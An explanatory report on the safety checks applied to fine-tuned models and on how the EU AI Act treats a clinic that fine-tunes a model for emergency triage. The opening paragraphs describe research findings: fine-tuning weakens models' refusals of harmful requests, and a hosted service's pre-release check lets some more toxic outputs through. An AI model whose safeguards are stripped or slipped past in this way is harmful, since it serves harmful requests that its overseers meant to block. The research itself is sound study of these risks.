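When Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini in 2025, the log showed that OpenAI ran a 13-minute safety check against its usage policies before making the model available. Training on Dolly and Alpaca made the open models comply with more harmful requests, but the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models complied with fewer than the original did. The researchers couldn't tell whether OpenAI had changed the training or was filtering the answers.

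The checks didn't catch everything. When the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini models did comply with requests for hate speech, some of their answers were more toxic than any from the original model. A clinic that runs its own test on a hosted service should ask the provider for permission first. OpenAI flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because SORRY-Bench includes requests for political persuasion. The researchers then had to drop ten requests from some of their tests.

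Since OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, many organisations will move to models with downloadable weights. Nobody else will check those adapters before release.

### Responsibility under EU law

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model, normally the company that developed it, to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. A clinic that fine-tunes such a model could seem to become the provider of a new one.

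The European Commission (2025) mostly rejected that reading in its guidelines for model providers. Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, its capabilities or its systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm that the Act associates with the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold is training that uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. The Commission gives the same threshold in its *General FAQ* and expects most fine-tuning to fall below it.

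The clinic is far below the threshold. Computation grows with the size of the model and the number of training tokens, so for a fixed model the limit is about a third of the original tokens. For a model trained on six trillion tokens, like Olmo 3, the limit is about two trillion. The clinic's whole cross-validation uses 2.2 million tokens, about a millionth of that limit.

If the clinic can't find out or estimate the computation used to train the original model, the guidelines instead set the threshold at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. At six operations per weight per token, an 8-billion-weight model reaches the lower threshold after about 700 billion training tokens. Even SHINE's six billion tokens of hypernetwork training would use less than 1% of that threshold.

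A company that exceeded the threshold would have to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the company would take on all the duties for such models, including notifying the Commission.

The compute threshold is a weak indicator of safety. According to *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025), one disadvantage of compute thresholds is that they miss changes that use little compute but still increase risk. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, refusals weakened in 84 models after only 200 training steps each. One alternative is to classify modifications by type. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reports that Hacker and Holweg count system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and reinforcement learning from human feedback as substantial. Under that approach, the clinic's modification might count as substantial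 if it trained its model with rewards based on nurses' choices, even if it used only a few.

The Commission's guidelines aren't legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. The Commission says its approach may change as people use more computation to modify models. The guidelines leave open who counts as the modifier when a customer fine-tunes a model through a hosted service. Who controls the weights may be an important factor, and the service usually does.

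The European Commission has been able to enforce the duties of model providers since August 2, 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

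The Act's separate rules for AI systems, meaning finished applications, are more relevant to the clinic. According to the law firm CMS in *General-purpose AI models*, a company that fine-tunes a model modestly and sells the result under its own brand is the provider of the system but not of the model. Someone who modifies an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk may also become its provider, according to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). Another law firm, Freshfields, gives the example of putting a general chatbot to a high-risk use. This rule has no compute threshold.

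The Act's list of high-risk uses includes triage of emergency patients, so the clinic's sorting system may count as high-risk. An exception covers systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision. But under draft guidance that the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *EU AI Act News* (2026), a system that gives a specific recommendation plays a decisive role and falls outside the exception. A label such as "emergency care" looks like a specific recommendation, even if a nurse makes the final decision.

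The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Mayer Brown, they will apply to listed uses from December 2, 2027, and to safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2, 2028. Systems already in service by then will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. It is unclear whether public authorities will get the same extra time.
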